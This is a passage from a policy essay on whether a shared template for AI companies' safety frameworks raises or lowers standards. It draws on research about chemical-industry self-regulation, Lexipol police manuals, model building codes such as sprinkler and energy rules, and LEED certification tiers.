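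Getting adopters to take the updates is harder. A company can copy METR's text without telling METR, so METR can't know whom to notify of a new edition. A company that has edited its copy must also work out how each change fits with its own wording. In the bond market, some less experienced law firms made mistakes when they adapted the new clauses. The prospectuses for Belize and Guatemala, for instance, left out the usual paragraph that stops a government from counting bonds it controls in a vote. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes how uncoordinated additions to a standard form can go unused for years until somebody relies on them in a dispute.

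AI companies do have regular opportunities to update. METR's example commits the developer to reviewing its framework at least once a year, and METR's index of company policies lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. An AI company can replace its whole framework in a day, whereas a government can't easily rewrite a bond it has already sold. The company can therefore easily adopt a clearer definition or a better test from the template's latest edition. But it can just as easily keep its old promise when the new edition contains a more demanding one, such as a stricter condition for pausing development.

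## The view that templates spread the form and not the substance

Some sociologists doubt that a company's published promises affect what it does, an assumption shared by the hopeful and pessimistic views. They think developers that adopt a template may end up with nearly identical documents while each keeps testing, securing and releasing its models much as before.

### Why organisations adopt rules and then work around them

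By the 1970s, researchers had often found that an organisation's official rules and plans were a poor guide to what its staff did. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt accepted rules and departments anyway because these make them look responsible, whether or not the work improves. A company puts up "no smoking" signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if it never enforces them. It commissions economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads, and if a plan fails, its managers can point to the forecasts as proof that they acted prudently.

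Such rules often hinder the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and cost money to follow. But an organisation that rejects them looks careless. Many organisations therefore keep the rules on paper and let staff work around them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They state their goals vaguely, leave decisions to professionals and avoid collecting figures that would reveal the gap between rules and practice. In one of the article's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Organisations in the same industry then look similar on paper but "may show much diversity in actual practice".

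Decoupling is most likely where outsiders can't easily judge the results. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught its pupils badly. Both situations apply to an AI developer, whose customers can judge a model's code but not its security. If Meyer and Rowan are right, staff are more likely to work around a safety framework than around a target for coding performance.

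Meyer and Rowan didn't regard decoupling as fraud. In their account, staff often believe in the official rules and work informally to avoid public embarrassment. The two sociologists took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good. Their article offers hypotheses and examples, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### Three pressures that make organisations alike

DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), described a paradox in which "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them". They called its three causes coercive, mimetic and normative.

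Coercive pressure comes from regulations and mandates. For AI developers, the clearest candidates are the EU code of practice and California's SB 53. Since SB 53 holds a company only to its own framework, the company could in principle comply by writing a framework that has the right headings but makes undemanding promises.

Mimetic pressure is the pull to imitate others when the right choice is unclear. Nobody knows how much risk a developer should tolerate, and a company can defend a threshold it copied from a respected rival more easily than one it invented. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published frameworks within months of Anthropic's, may have reasoned this way.

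Normative pressure comes from shared professional standards, such as the approaches a particular school or association promotes, according to *Institutional Isomorphism*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the essay. In AI, it could come from staff who change employers and advisers who serve several companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and METR and SaferAI both advised G42. Someone who helped write one framework is likely to reuse its headings in the next.

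Governments, rivals and advisers were all encouraging safety policies by the autumn of 2023, so it is hard to tell which pressure mattered most. The policies may also be similar for the simpler reason that companies facing the same danger can reach the same answer independently. Three developers may all list biological weapons, for example, because each is worried about them.

### How police chiefs respond to news of their peers

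In *Police reform from the top down*, Adams, McCrain and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of peers with an experiment. In early 2022 they emailed a survey to 13,287 US police chiefs and sheriffs, and 1,331, about one in ten, completed it. The survey was about civilian review boards, which let members of the public investigate complaints against officers. Fewer than 200 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies have an active board, and most police leaders are sceptical of them.

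The researchers randomly assigned respondents to four groups. One group received no information. Two groups read how many residents of their own state supported such boards, either with or without the power to discipline officers. These figures came from a poll of 16,840 people. The fourth group read that over 60 per cent of agencies in a survey of major cities had boards that could investigate complaints but not impose discipline. The table shows how each message changed the answers, in standard deviations, compared with no information.

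| Message | General feeling about boards | Willingness to set one up | Number of powers a board should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| State poll on boards that only investigate | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.18 |
| State poll on boards that also discipline | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.30 |
| Most big-city agencies surveyed have boards | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.24 |

All three effects on powers and the effect of peers on general feeling are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The effect of peers on willingness to set up a board is not significant at that level, and this is the answer closest to an actual decision.

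The news that big cities had boards improved police leaders' feelings towards boards, which neither poll did. It also raised support by 12 percentage points for letting boards investigate complaints and by 17 for letting them hear citizens' appeals, but it did not raise support for letting them impose discipline. Police leaders became more favorable to roughly the kind of board that the big cities had, which leaves punishment to the chief. Adams and colleagues point out that their message mentioned only that other agencies had boards, not whether the boards worked, so the response was closer to imitation than to learning.

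The experiment measured opinions, and nobody knows whether any respondent went on to set up a board. Boards also do not always do what reformers hope. In Los Angeles, a board overruled more than 70 per cent of the police chief's decisions to fire officers for misconduct.

More encouragingly, respondents whose agencies already had a board felt more positive about boards than other respondents, by nearly a full standard deviation, and more of them wanted to expand their board's powers (7.1 per cent) than to reduce them (1.7 per cent). A weak structure may therefore gain support once it exists, although the agencies friendliest to oversight may have been the first to set up boards.

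### The chemical industry's shared code

Researchers have tested for decoupling more directly in the chemical industry, where they could compare a shared code with what companies did. American chemical companies adopted the code, Responsible Care, in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Responsible Care also became a template. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, and other industries had based similar programmes on it.

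Every member of the main US trade association had to adopt its six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up these practices but not to achieve specific results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and by 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". METR's pre-frontier draft is similar in that each developer fills in its own thresholds.

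King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that large US plants must file, which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

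Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their lines of business. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left during the period, so this stricter comparison rested on few cases. Neither method found evidence that members improved faster.

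The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and it improved faster after the code began. Almost all of that acceleration came from non-members, while members improved at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to firms that hadn't joined, which would mean it raised standards mainly among non-members.

They also describe a shared code as a "smoke screen". Without one, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use those differences to identify the careless ones. The code hides the differences and gives a firm some protection after an accident, because the firm can show that it followed accepted practice. AI frameworks could have the same effect if a careless developer's policy became hard to distinguish from a careful one's.

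### The problem of who joins

Comparisons of members and non-members can mislead, because firms choose whether to join. Suppose some firms find pollution hard to reduce and cut it by 2 per cent a year, while the rest cut it by 8 per cent. Suppose also that joining a programme changes nothing. If the struggling firms make up three quarters of the members and a quarter of the non-members, members will improve by 3.5 per cent a year on average and non-members by 6.5 per cent. The programme would look harmful although it had no effect. If instead the firms that join would have improved anyway, a programme with no effect would look beneficial.

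*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later manuscript by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this problem with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would affect a company's decision to join Responsible Care without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, but it would not by itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. They used such factors to estimate how membership affects a plant's pollution, apart from differences between firms that join and firms that don't.

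Before this correction, membership appeared to raise a plant's toxic air pollution per worker by more than 20 per cent. The corrected estimate was between 2 and 5 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent harm was due to the kind of firm that joined. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Pollution per worker was falling by about 6 per cent a year across all the plants, so even a 2 per cent reduction would equal only about four months of the general decline. Some versions of the analysis showed an increase of 7 to 9 per cent, significant only at the looser 10 per cent level.

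Gamper-Rabindran and Finger examined only the pollution code. Managers may have put more effort into preventing accidents after Bhopal, which these figures would not measure. The estimates would also understate the code's benefits if it led non-members to improve. The data end before the association required outside certification in 2002. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to Lenox's findings that October by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. The two studies are therefore good evidence about a code that nobody outside the company checks, but little evidence about one with independent inspections.

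King and Lenox point to nuclear power as a contrast. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice showed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation works only when well-informed outsiders can impose penalties. METR's pre-frontier draft has a blank for an outside auditor, which on this evidence may matter more than the blanks for test scores.

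### How to tell this view from the other two

All three views predict that developers' documents will become more alike, so comparing the documents cannot show which view is right. After adopting a template, developers with the weakest safety practices should become more careful if templates raise the floor, while those with the strictest should become less careful if templates act as ceilings. The sociological view predicts little change in either group.

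A researcher would therefore need to measure conduct before and after adoption, and compare the adopters with similar developers that had no template. The researcher might check whether a company finished its promised tests before each release, how long independent testers took to get round its safeguards, and whether an auditor found its security as strong as it had stated. Who joins would be a problem here too, because the companies that publish frameworks include the best-known developers, which face more scrutiny than most and might have become more careful anyway.

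The chemical studies were possible because the law required plants to report their emissions every year. Nobody publishes a comparable record of AI developers' safeguards, so the evidence consists mostly of single cases. If the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is correct, OpenAI's conduct fell short of its written policy, but that doesn't show that a template caused the gap. A company can also be more careful than its policy requires. If Anthropic took any precautions against cyberattacks by Claude Mythos Preview, it did more than its policy required. A score based only on the text of the frameworks would miss both kinds of gap.

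## Whether adopters cut a template down or build it up: police manuals and building codes

A template's effect also depends on how adopters edit it. METR lets developers change its example framework freely, so one company could tighten a threshold that another deletes. No public record shows such edits at AI companies, but American police departments and state governments have edited shared texts for decades. Most of the police manuals come from a company that sells them to the departments, and its rules on force start close to the legal minimum. The building codes come from an association whose voters don't pay for the buildings, and states often remove requirements that builders consider too expensive.

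### How one company came to write police manuals

Each US law enforcement agency sets its own rules, and thousands now buy them from Lexipol, a private company based in California. *Lexipol* (Eagly and Schwartz, 2018) traces the company's history through contracts, emails and court records.

Lexipol grew out of a California law that protected police agencies from some lawsuits over car chases if they had a written pursuit policy. Bruce Praet, a former police officer who defended departments in court, wrote such a policy for his clients in the 1990s and then drafted an entire manual. By 2002 his law firm maintained the manuals of about 40 agencies. He and two partners founded Lexipol in 2003 to take over this work. The company had almost 1,000 customers by 2009 and 3,000 in 35 states by 2017. About 2,500 of those 3,000 were police and sheriff's departments, and the rest were mostly fire and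 probation departments.

Eagly and Schwartz sent public records requests to the 200 largest police and sheriff's departments in California. They found that 174 departments bought Lexipol's services or received them through an insurer, and all but eight of those departments used a manual with Lexipol's copyright notice. The largest departments were much less likely to subscribe.

| Officers in the department | Share that subscribed | Number that subscribed |
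|---|---|---|
| 48–99 | 95% | 91 of 96 |
| 100–199 | 93% | 53 of 57 |
| 200–499 | 85% | 23 of 27 |
| 500–999 | 50% | 5 of 10 |
| 1,000 or more | 20% | 2 of 10 |

Price helps to explain why so many small departments subscribed. Lexipol charged the sheriff's office in rural Calaveras County $8,600 for its first year. In a sales pitch to Long Beach, the company estimated that an officer assigned to maintain a manual could spend 50 to 80 per cent of their time on it, and that an officer could cost more than $100,000 in salary and benefits. Some insurers pay for the subscription, and one gives more than 100 California agencies access.

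Drafting costs therefore seem to matter much more to police departments than to AI companies. The Intercept's *Private Company Moves to Profit From New York's Police Reforms* describes how Saranac Lake, a village with 12 officers, turned to Lexipol in 2020 after New York's governor ordered every department to produce a reform plan. Its mayor said that police policy had until then been made "on the fly". Even a minimal manual could help a department like this a good deal.

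### What departments change

Lexipol gives each new subscriber a draft manual for its state and labels each policy as law, best practice or discretionary. It advises departments to be careful about changing anything that comes from the law. They may change best practices "if necessary, with caution", and they may alter or drop discretionary policies, such as the rules for letterheads, as they please. The labels help a police chief see which edits are legally safe, but they also discourage changes to best-practice policies, where the law leaves the department a choice.

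Lexipol told the law professors Eagly and Schwartz that subscribers change 20 per cent of the manual's text on average. About 60 per cent of subscribers change less than that. Neither Lexipol nor the professors measured how many of the edits were substantive, so the average doesn't show whether departments make the manual stricter. Some edits may only insert the department's name, while replacing "should" with "shall" in a sentence about neck holds would turn advice into a rule but barely affect the percentage.

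Substantive edits also take effort to keep. When a department accepts an update from Lexipol, the new text replaces its own version of that section. A department that has added a stricter rule must reject the update or merge the two versions by hand to keep it. Lexipol's daily training exercises follow the standard manual, so a department with different rules has to write its own.

Departments may also struggle to find out why Lexipol chose a particular wording. In 2015 a police sergeant in Irvine, California, asked the company for the source of its definition of force and whether its use of "imminent" came from case law. A representative replied only that both followed federal guidelines. Lexipol has guide sheets that explain its policies, but its executives admitted that subscribers had trouble finding them online.

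The company has since described a more open process. According to Lexipol's *Our Commitment to Public Safety Policy Transparency*, every new policy comes with a guide sheet, and every update shows the changes and the reasons for them. Customers can accept, reject or customise each part. Lexipol knows who uses its text and can send them every new edition, which largely solves a problem that METR still faces. But a chief who accepts updates without checking them can lose a stricter local rule.

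### Why the policy on force stays near the legal minimum

The constitutional standard for police use of force comes from *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, was having an insulin reaction when police officers stopped, beat and injured him. The Court held that an officer's force must be "objectively reasonable". Judges consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting arrest or trying to escape. Judges must assess the officer's choice as a reasonable officer on the scene would have seen it, without hindsight.

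A department can't lawfully authorise more force than this standard allows, but it can authorise less. *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform* (Eagly and Schwartz, 2022) found that Lexipol's model policy on force stays close to the constitutional minimum. The policy lets officers use the force that reasonably appears necessary to them at the time, and it doesn't require them to exhaust reasonable alternatives first. It rarely contains the word "shall", and Praet has called this rare use one of the company's "secret sauces".

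Other police organisations have recommended stricter rules. In 2016 the Police Executive Research Forum, which studies police policy, described the *Graham* standard as "necessary but not sufficient" and proposed a ban on shooting at moving vehicles. Lexipol warns in its policy that such shots are rarely effective, but allows them when an officer reasonably believes there is no other reasonable way to avert the threat. After a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, Lexipol restricted one kind of neck hold to situations that justify deadly force. It included a complete ban only where state law required one.

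Lexipol objects to firm rules mainly because of lawsuits. Michael Ranalli, a manager at the company, argues that an officer acting reasonably will eventually break any absolute ban. The injured person's lawyer can then show the jury that the officer broke the department's own rule, even if the officer met the constitutional standard.

Lexipol also has a commercial reason to care about lawsuits, because it sells its manual as protection against them. It claimed on one slide that Oregon agencies that had fully adopted its policies faced 45 per cent fewer litigated claims than agencies that didn't participate. Eagly and Schwartz received no data to support such claims, and a Lexipol executive told them that he hoped to work towards a "more statistically defensible" link. Lexipol states in its contracts that it has no liability for its products and that the police chief is the policymaker, so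 the department has to defend any faulty text.

Lexipol can write policies that exceed the minimum for customers who need them. New Orleans paid it $295,000 to help develop policies that the US Justice Department had required after a civil rights investigation. The company's standard text is probably modest because most of its customers want legal protection, and few have a federal agency demanding stricter rules.

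Adopting a template can also remove a rule that a department already had. More than 80 per cent of 641 agencies surveyed in 2006 and 2007 had a force continuum, a scale that matches the force an officer may use to the resistance the officer meets. Lexipol's *Community Members* explains that the company's policy has no continuum because it follows *Graham*. A department that replaced its old manual with Lexipol's would therefore lose its continuum unless somebody wrote it back in. It is debatable whether that loss matters, since the Police Executive Research Forum also considers these scales too rigid.

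### Lexipol and California's 2019 law

Lexipol also tried to keep the legal minimum from rising. In 2018 California's legislature considered but did not pass AB 931, which would have allowed deadly force only when necessary to defend against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Praet called the bill "ill-conceived and dangerous" and urged police officers of every rank to campaign against it.

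A second bill, AB 392, became law in 2019 and took effect in January 2020. It allows deadly force only when "necessary", and it makes the officer's conduct before the shooting relevant to that judgement. Before passing the bill, legislators weakened it by removing a definition of "necessary" and a requirement to de-escalate, meaning to try to calm a situation before it turns violent. Praet's law firm then told Lexipol's California subscribers that the *Graham* standard had survived, and referred to changes that "we were able to convince the Legislature to add". Eagly and Schwartz could not establish how much influence Lexipol had.

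In a webinar after the governor signed the bill, Praet said that the standard was "the exact same thing we've had for the last fifty years". But according to an earlier state senate analysis, the bill would go further than *Graham*. The district attorney of Riverside County, who decides whether to prosecute officers there, said that the bill contained "meaningful changes" and that he would ask whether an officer's use of force had been necessary. In July 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California sued the city of Pomona, arguing that the Lexipol policies and training the city paid for did not conform to the new law.

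If the district attorney is right, departments that rely on Praet's reading face a legal risk that they pay Lexipol to reduce. A manual written to match the legal minimum has no margin for error. If the law becomes stricter and the drafter underestimates the change, every department that uses the text can fall below the minimum at the same time. A department whose own rules already limited deadly force to cases of necessity would have had little to change.

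### Lexipol's reply and the missing comparison

Lexipol disputes much of this account. In its *Detailed Response to Indiana Law Journal*, the company denies that it refused to incorporate common reforms. Its spokesperson told The Intercept that many of its policies go beyond the law, and that it requires officers to consider and use de-escalation "when time and circumstances permit". She also argued that a complete ban on shooting at vehicles would prevent officers from stopping a terrorist using a car as a weapon.

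Lexipol is right about some of its text. Eagly and Schwartz noted in 2018 that its California manual already included a duty to intercede and a policy on shooting at moving vehicles. On de-escalation, the two sides may partly be reading the same wording differently. An instruction to de-escalate when circumstances permit is a requirement, as Lexipol maintains, but the officer decides whether circumstances permit it.

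A more serious limitation is that Eagly and Schwartz did not compare Lexipol's policies with those of departments that write their own, so they can't tell whether California's manuals would be stricter without the company. Many large departments also stay close to *Graham*. Brandon Garrett and Seth Stoughton reviewed the policies of the country's 50 largest agencies and found that about half relied on language from *Graham* and the Court's related decisions.

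Lexipol could be raising standards in one department and lowering them in another. Saranac Lake had little written policy for a template to weaken. A large city with a detailed policy has more to lose, but in the California sample eight of the ten largest departments kept writing their own manuals. The departments most able to draft stricter rules were the least likely to hand over the drafting, which limits the harm the template could do among them. Their rules aren't necessarily stricter, though, because large departments can write weak policies too.

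Buying a professional manual doesn't guarantee that the rules will work. South Bend, Indiana, paid Lexipol nearly $95,000 for a manual that required officers to wear body cameras but, according to The Intercept, didn't require them to turn the cameras on. When a South Bend officer killed Eric Logan in 2019, the officer's camera was off.

### Whether stricter rules reduce force

The argument over Lexipol's wording matters only if written rules affect what officers do. Eagly and Schwartz collected several examples that suggest they do. After New York's police banned shooting at moving vehicles in 1972, shooting incidents fell by a third within a year, and fewer officers were injured or killed. Dallas recorded 18 per cent fewer uses of force a year after it introduced de-escalation training. Nationally, fatal police shootings fell by 16 per cent after the Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that officers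 may not shoot a fleeing person who poses no threat.

Most of these figures compare the periods before and after a reform. Departments often change their rules after a scandal or an unusually violent year, when the numbers might have fallen anyway, and they may change their training and leadership at the same time. Campaign Zero, an advocacy group, instead compared 100 large jurisdictions and found fewer police killings where policies were more restrictive, but critics have questioned its data. Eagly and Schwartz acknowledge that the research doesn't prove that stricter policies reduce force, and add that a new rule may achieve little if supervisors ignore it or nobody punishes violations.

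A more recent meta-analysis of police reforms by AIR (2025), a research institute, is less conclusive. Incidents of force were 11 per cent less frequent in the groups with reforms than in the comparison groups, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 25 per cent reduction to a 5 per cent increase. Public complaints were 18 per cent lower, with an interval from a 39 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Neither result is statistically significant. The estimates cover reform efforts in general, so they don't isolate the effect of a stricter written rule.

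Even a rule that reduces force might not save a department money. Suppose, as an invented example, that a department uses force 100 times a year and pays $50,000 in 5 per cent of these incidents, for a total of $250,000. A stricter rule cuts the number of incidents to 89, but it also gives lawyers a clearer promise to quote, so 6 per cent of incidents now lead to a payment. The total rises to $267,000. If the rule had cut incidents to 80, the total would have fallen to $240,000.

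In this example, the stricter rule saves the department money only if it prevents more than about 17 per cent of incidents. A smaller reduction would still prevent injuries, but a department that bought its manual to save on lawsuits would have reason to delete the rule. Nobody has published the figures to do this calculation for real departments, so neither Lexipol's claim that strict rules increase liability nor the hope that they reduce it has been tested.

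### How governments enact and amend model building codes

A model code is a set of building rules that a private or professional body writes for governments to enact. The main publisher in the United States is the International Code Council, an association of building and fire officials, builders and other professionals, which issues new editions every three years. Its codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, usually by naming an edition and listing its changes. The council can't stop a state from deleting a requirement or keeping an old edition for a decade.

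States then decide how far their towns and cities may change the state code. Some, such as Virginia, allow no local amendments. Others allow only stricter ones. California, for example, has traditionally let cities add requirements justified by local climate, geology or terrain, but not drop the state's own. A third group lets local governments make the code stricter or looser.

Here is how these rules work in an invented state whose code has a strictness of 50. Three towns in the state would set their codes at 20, 50 and 80 if they were free to choose.

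| Amendment rule | Town that wants 20 | Town that wants 50 | Town that wants 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only stricter allowed | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Either direction allowed | 20 | 50 | 80 |

If the state allows no amendments, the code is both a floor and a ceiling. If it allows only stricter ones, the code is only a floor, and the average strictness rises to 60. If it allows both stricter and looser ones, the code is neither, although it may save the towns some drafting.

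The second rule, which lets towns only make the state code stricter, looks best in the table because the state's own level stays at 50. But builders who know that no town can go below that level have a strong reason to lobby for a weaker state code, and the rule doesn't help the state choose a strict one.

### Home fire sprinklers

The council's 2009 residential code required fire sprinklers in every new one- or two-family house from January 2011, one of its most disputed requirements. The council's voting members, mostly public officials, had approved the requirement in 2008. Fire officials supported it because sprinklers can control a fire before firefighters arrive. Home builders objected that sprinklers would add thousands of dollars to the price of a house, and lobbied state governments to remove the requirement from the code.

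The builders got their way in almost every state. Most states adopted later editions of the code but deleted the sprinkler requirement or made it optional. Only California, Maryland and the District of Columbia went on to require sprinklers in all new houses. A few other states require them in certain houses, such as very large ones in Massachusetts.

Pennsylvania shows how much the adoption procedure can matter. The state used to adopt new editions automatically, so the requirement took effect there in January 2011. It was unpopular, and the legislature repealed it that April. The same act made later improvements harder to adopt by ending automatic adoption and requiring two thirds of an advisory council to support each new provision.

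More than a dozen states also stopped local governments from requiring sprinklers. Texas cities may amend the residential code in other respects, but a state law bars them from requiring sprinklers in new one- and two-family houses unless they already did so by the start of 2009. Arizona has a similar law. In the invented state above, the equivalent would be a requirement of zero that none of the three towns could raise. The town that wanted 80 would have less protection than if the state had made no rule.

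These bans are the clearest case of a formal ceiling in either field. The ceiling came from opposition to the council's template, which had asked for more protection. A national requirement gave builders a reason to organise in every state at once, and in some places they won a ban that also binds cities that might have acted alone. A drafter who asks for much more than adopters will accept can therefore leave the strictest adopters worse off.

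### The energy code

States have varied more in how they treat the council's energy code, which covers insulation, windows, heating and similar features. When the Department of Energy finds that a new edition would save energy, federal law requires each state to review its residential energy code, but a state may decline to adopt the new edition if it gives its reasons.

Because states amend the model code, the edition a state adopts is a poor guide to what it requires. The department estimated that the 2021 edition would reduce energy use in new homes by about 9 per cent compared with the 2018 edition. A state that adopted the 2021 edition but removed provisions worth 6 of those 9 points would get only a third of that reduction. The department therefore assesses what each state's amended code achieves, and it has found that some perform like an older edition than the one they are based on.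 California and Washington, by contrast, have written energy codes stricter than the model, and some towns add their own requirements.

Recent laws in both kinds of state block most changes to residential building codes. In 2023 North Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto and froze most of the state's residential code until 2031, which blocked a planned update to its energy rules. In 2025 California suspended most new state and local residential building standards until June 2031 to hold down housing costs. California's existing requirements remain strict, but its cities have temporarily lost much of their freedom to exceed them.

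The dispute has also changed who writes the model energy code. Local officials voted in large numbers for a stricter 2021 edition, and home builders challenged the outcome. In March 2021 the council ended the officials' final vote on the code and gave the decision to committees that represent builders, manufacturers and other interests alongside government. Opponents of a strict template who gain more influence over the next edition don't have to edit it state by state.

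### What decides the direction of the edits

Lexipol needs departments to renew their subscriptions, so it has little reason to write rules that they would delete. The fire officials who voted to require sprinklers didn't depend on renewals, and states deleted their rule. METR is more like the fire officials, because it gives its example framework away and doesn't depend on sales to developers. If METR asked for much more than the law requires, developers would probably cut the most expensive parts.

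Liability can push an adopter to cut a template down or to build it up. An organisation that has to pay only when it breaks its own rules will want fewer of them, and California's SB 53 gives AI companies this incentive. One that has to pay for the harm itself also has a reason to keep rules that prevent harm. Insurers can strengthen that reason. Eagly and Schwartz cite research showing that insurers sometimes demand better policing from the cities they cover, because they lose money when officers injure people. But the same insurers also buy Lexipol's manual for their members, so they don't always favour stricter rules.

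The rules on amendments are easier to design than the incentives. METR's public-domain licence lets adopters weaken or strengthen the template without disclosing the changes. METR could instead publish a core that adopters may strengthen but not weaken if they want to say they follow the template. A company that wanted weaker terms could still copy the text without claiming to follow the template. States can hold their towns to a minimum building code because the towns cannot opt out.

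## Whether stricter terms survive beside a standard: green building tiers and open licences

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a voluntary rating scheme for green buildings, which the US Green Building Council introduced in 1998. Builders can aim for one of four tiers (Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum), so LEED shows what organisations do when extra effort is optional but earns them recognition. Software licences offer a comparison without that recognition, because programmers and AI developers choose among standard licences and get no award for picking a stricter one.

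### Where builders stop

Builders earn LEED points for measures from cheap ones, such as bicycle racks, to expensive ones, such as cleaning up contaminated land. Outside auditors check the points, and the total determines the tier. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) examined 5,238 new buildings rated under rules that allowed up to 69 points. A building needed 26 points to be Certified, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum.

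A point should save about as much energy or water at a score of 39 as at 38. Without the tiers, the number of buildings at each score should therefore change smoothly from one score to the next. Matisoff and colleagues estimated this pattern by leaving out the two scores on each side of every tier threshold and fitting a curve to the rest.

| Tier | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly at the line | Number the smooth curve predicts at the line |
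|---|---|---|---|
| Silver (33 points) | 66 | 494 | 148 |
| Gold (39 points) | 48 | 523 | 147 |
| Platinum (52 points) | 1 | 65 | 18 |

Very few builders finished one point short of a higher tier. As a check, the researchers looked for a similar jump at 43 points, where no tier begins, and found none. They concluded that almost 19 per cent of the buildings scored higher than they would have without the tiers. They estimated that the tiers added between 1,570 and 4,190 points in total, an average of 0.3 to 0.8 of a point per building, where the average score was 37.

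Some of the many builders who finished at 39 points would probably have finished at 37 or 38 otherwise, but others may have planned for 42 and dropped a few measures once they were sure of Gold. The published counts are consistent with both. At 39 and 40 points there are 590 more buildings than the curve predicts, while at 36 to 38 points there are only 209 fewer. There are also 911 fewer between 41 and 51. This comparison is rough, because Matisoff and colleagues scaled the curve to the full number of buildings after leaving out the most crowded scores, which makes its predictions too high elsewhere. But their economic model also implies that builders will stop at a tier's threshold, since further points bring no more marketing benefit until the next tier.

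Each LEED threshold therefore probably serves as a target for builders below it and a ceiling for some who would have gone further. The next tier weakens the ceiling effect by giving the most ambitious builders a reason to keep going. Only 50 buildings scored between 48 and 51 points, while 65 scored exactly 52. Nonprofits were about twice as likely as companies to reach Platinum (8.8 per cent against 4.3 per cent), so an owner's aims matter too.

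These figures count points and don't measure energy savings. A builder one point short of Gold can add the cheapest measure available, which may do little for the environment.

### What would happen with fewer tiers

Builders also take account of their neighbours. *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards*, by Rysman, Simcoe and Wang, studied 6,834 commercial buildings in 625 local markets that earned LEED certificates between March 2000 and June 2014. Buildings in the same market tended to have similar tiers, mainly because they shared local conditions. Once the researchers allowed for this, they found that builders tended to choose a higher tier where earlier buildings had low tiers, and a lower tier where earlier buildings had high ones. A likely reason is that a Platinum office stands out less in a district that already has several.

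The wish to stand out can therefore lower a builder's ambitions as well as raise them. Its influence is also small, accounting for only 0.58 per cent of all the variation. The study's observed factors together explain 3.5 per cent of the variation, and the wish to stand out accounts for 16.5 per cent of that explained part.

Rysman and colleagues then simulated a LEED scheme with two tiers instead of four. They counted Certified as 1, Silver as 2, Gold as 3 and Platinum as 4, and assumed every builder does just enough to reach its tier.

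| Tiers on offer | Buildings that move up because there are fewer tiers | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| All four | – | 2.39 |
| Certified and Silver | 106 of 1,217 | 1.84 |
| Certified and Gold | 128 of 3,475 | 2.02 |
| Certified and Platinum | 153 of 6,317 | 1.29 |

Some builders move up under every two-tier scheme, but the average level always falls. If only Certified and Gold remain, builders who would have reached Platinum stop at Gold, and most who would have reached Silver drop to Certified. Platinum is the worst choice for the upper tier because it is too expensive for most builders to attempt. In one estimate the researchers cite, Certified adds 0.66 per cent to construction costs, Gold 4.4 per cent and Platinum 6.5 per cent.

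The simulation assumes that builders and tenants would respond to two tiers much as they do to four, which nobody has tested. It still suggests that a standard with a single modest level fails to use its strictest adopters' willingness to do more, and that adding a very high second level helps little. A drafter such as METR could apply this to AI by publishing its example framework at several levels, with more outside testing or stronger security at each higher level. A strict developer could then claim credit for going beyond the minimum.

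An important weakness in the comparison with AI is that LEED certification can bring in money. Rysman and colleagues cite research that found rents about 3 per cent higher in green-rated offices than in otherwise identical ones. An AI company's customers may not pay more for precautions that mainly protect strangers, so a higher safety tier might need another reward, such as government contracts reserved for developers who reach it. It would also need auditors, because a company could otherwise give itself the top rating.

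### Local building rules above the model code

Some states offer towns a similar choice between levels. A stretch code is a ready-made energy code, stricter than the ordinary state code, that towns may adopt. Massachusetts introduced one in 2009.

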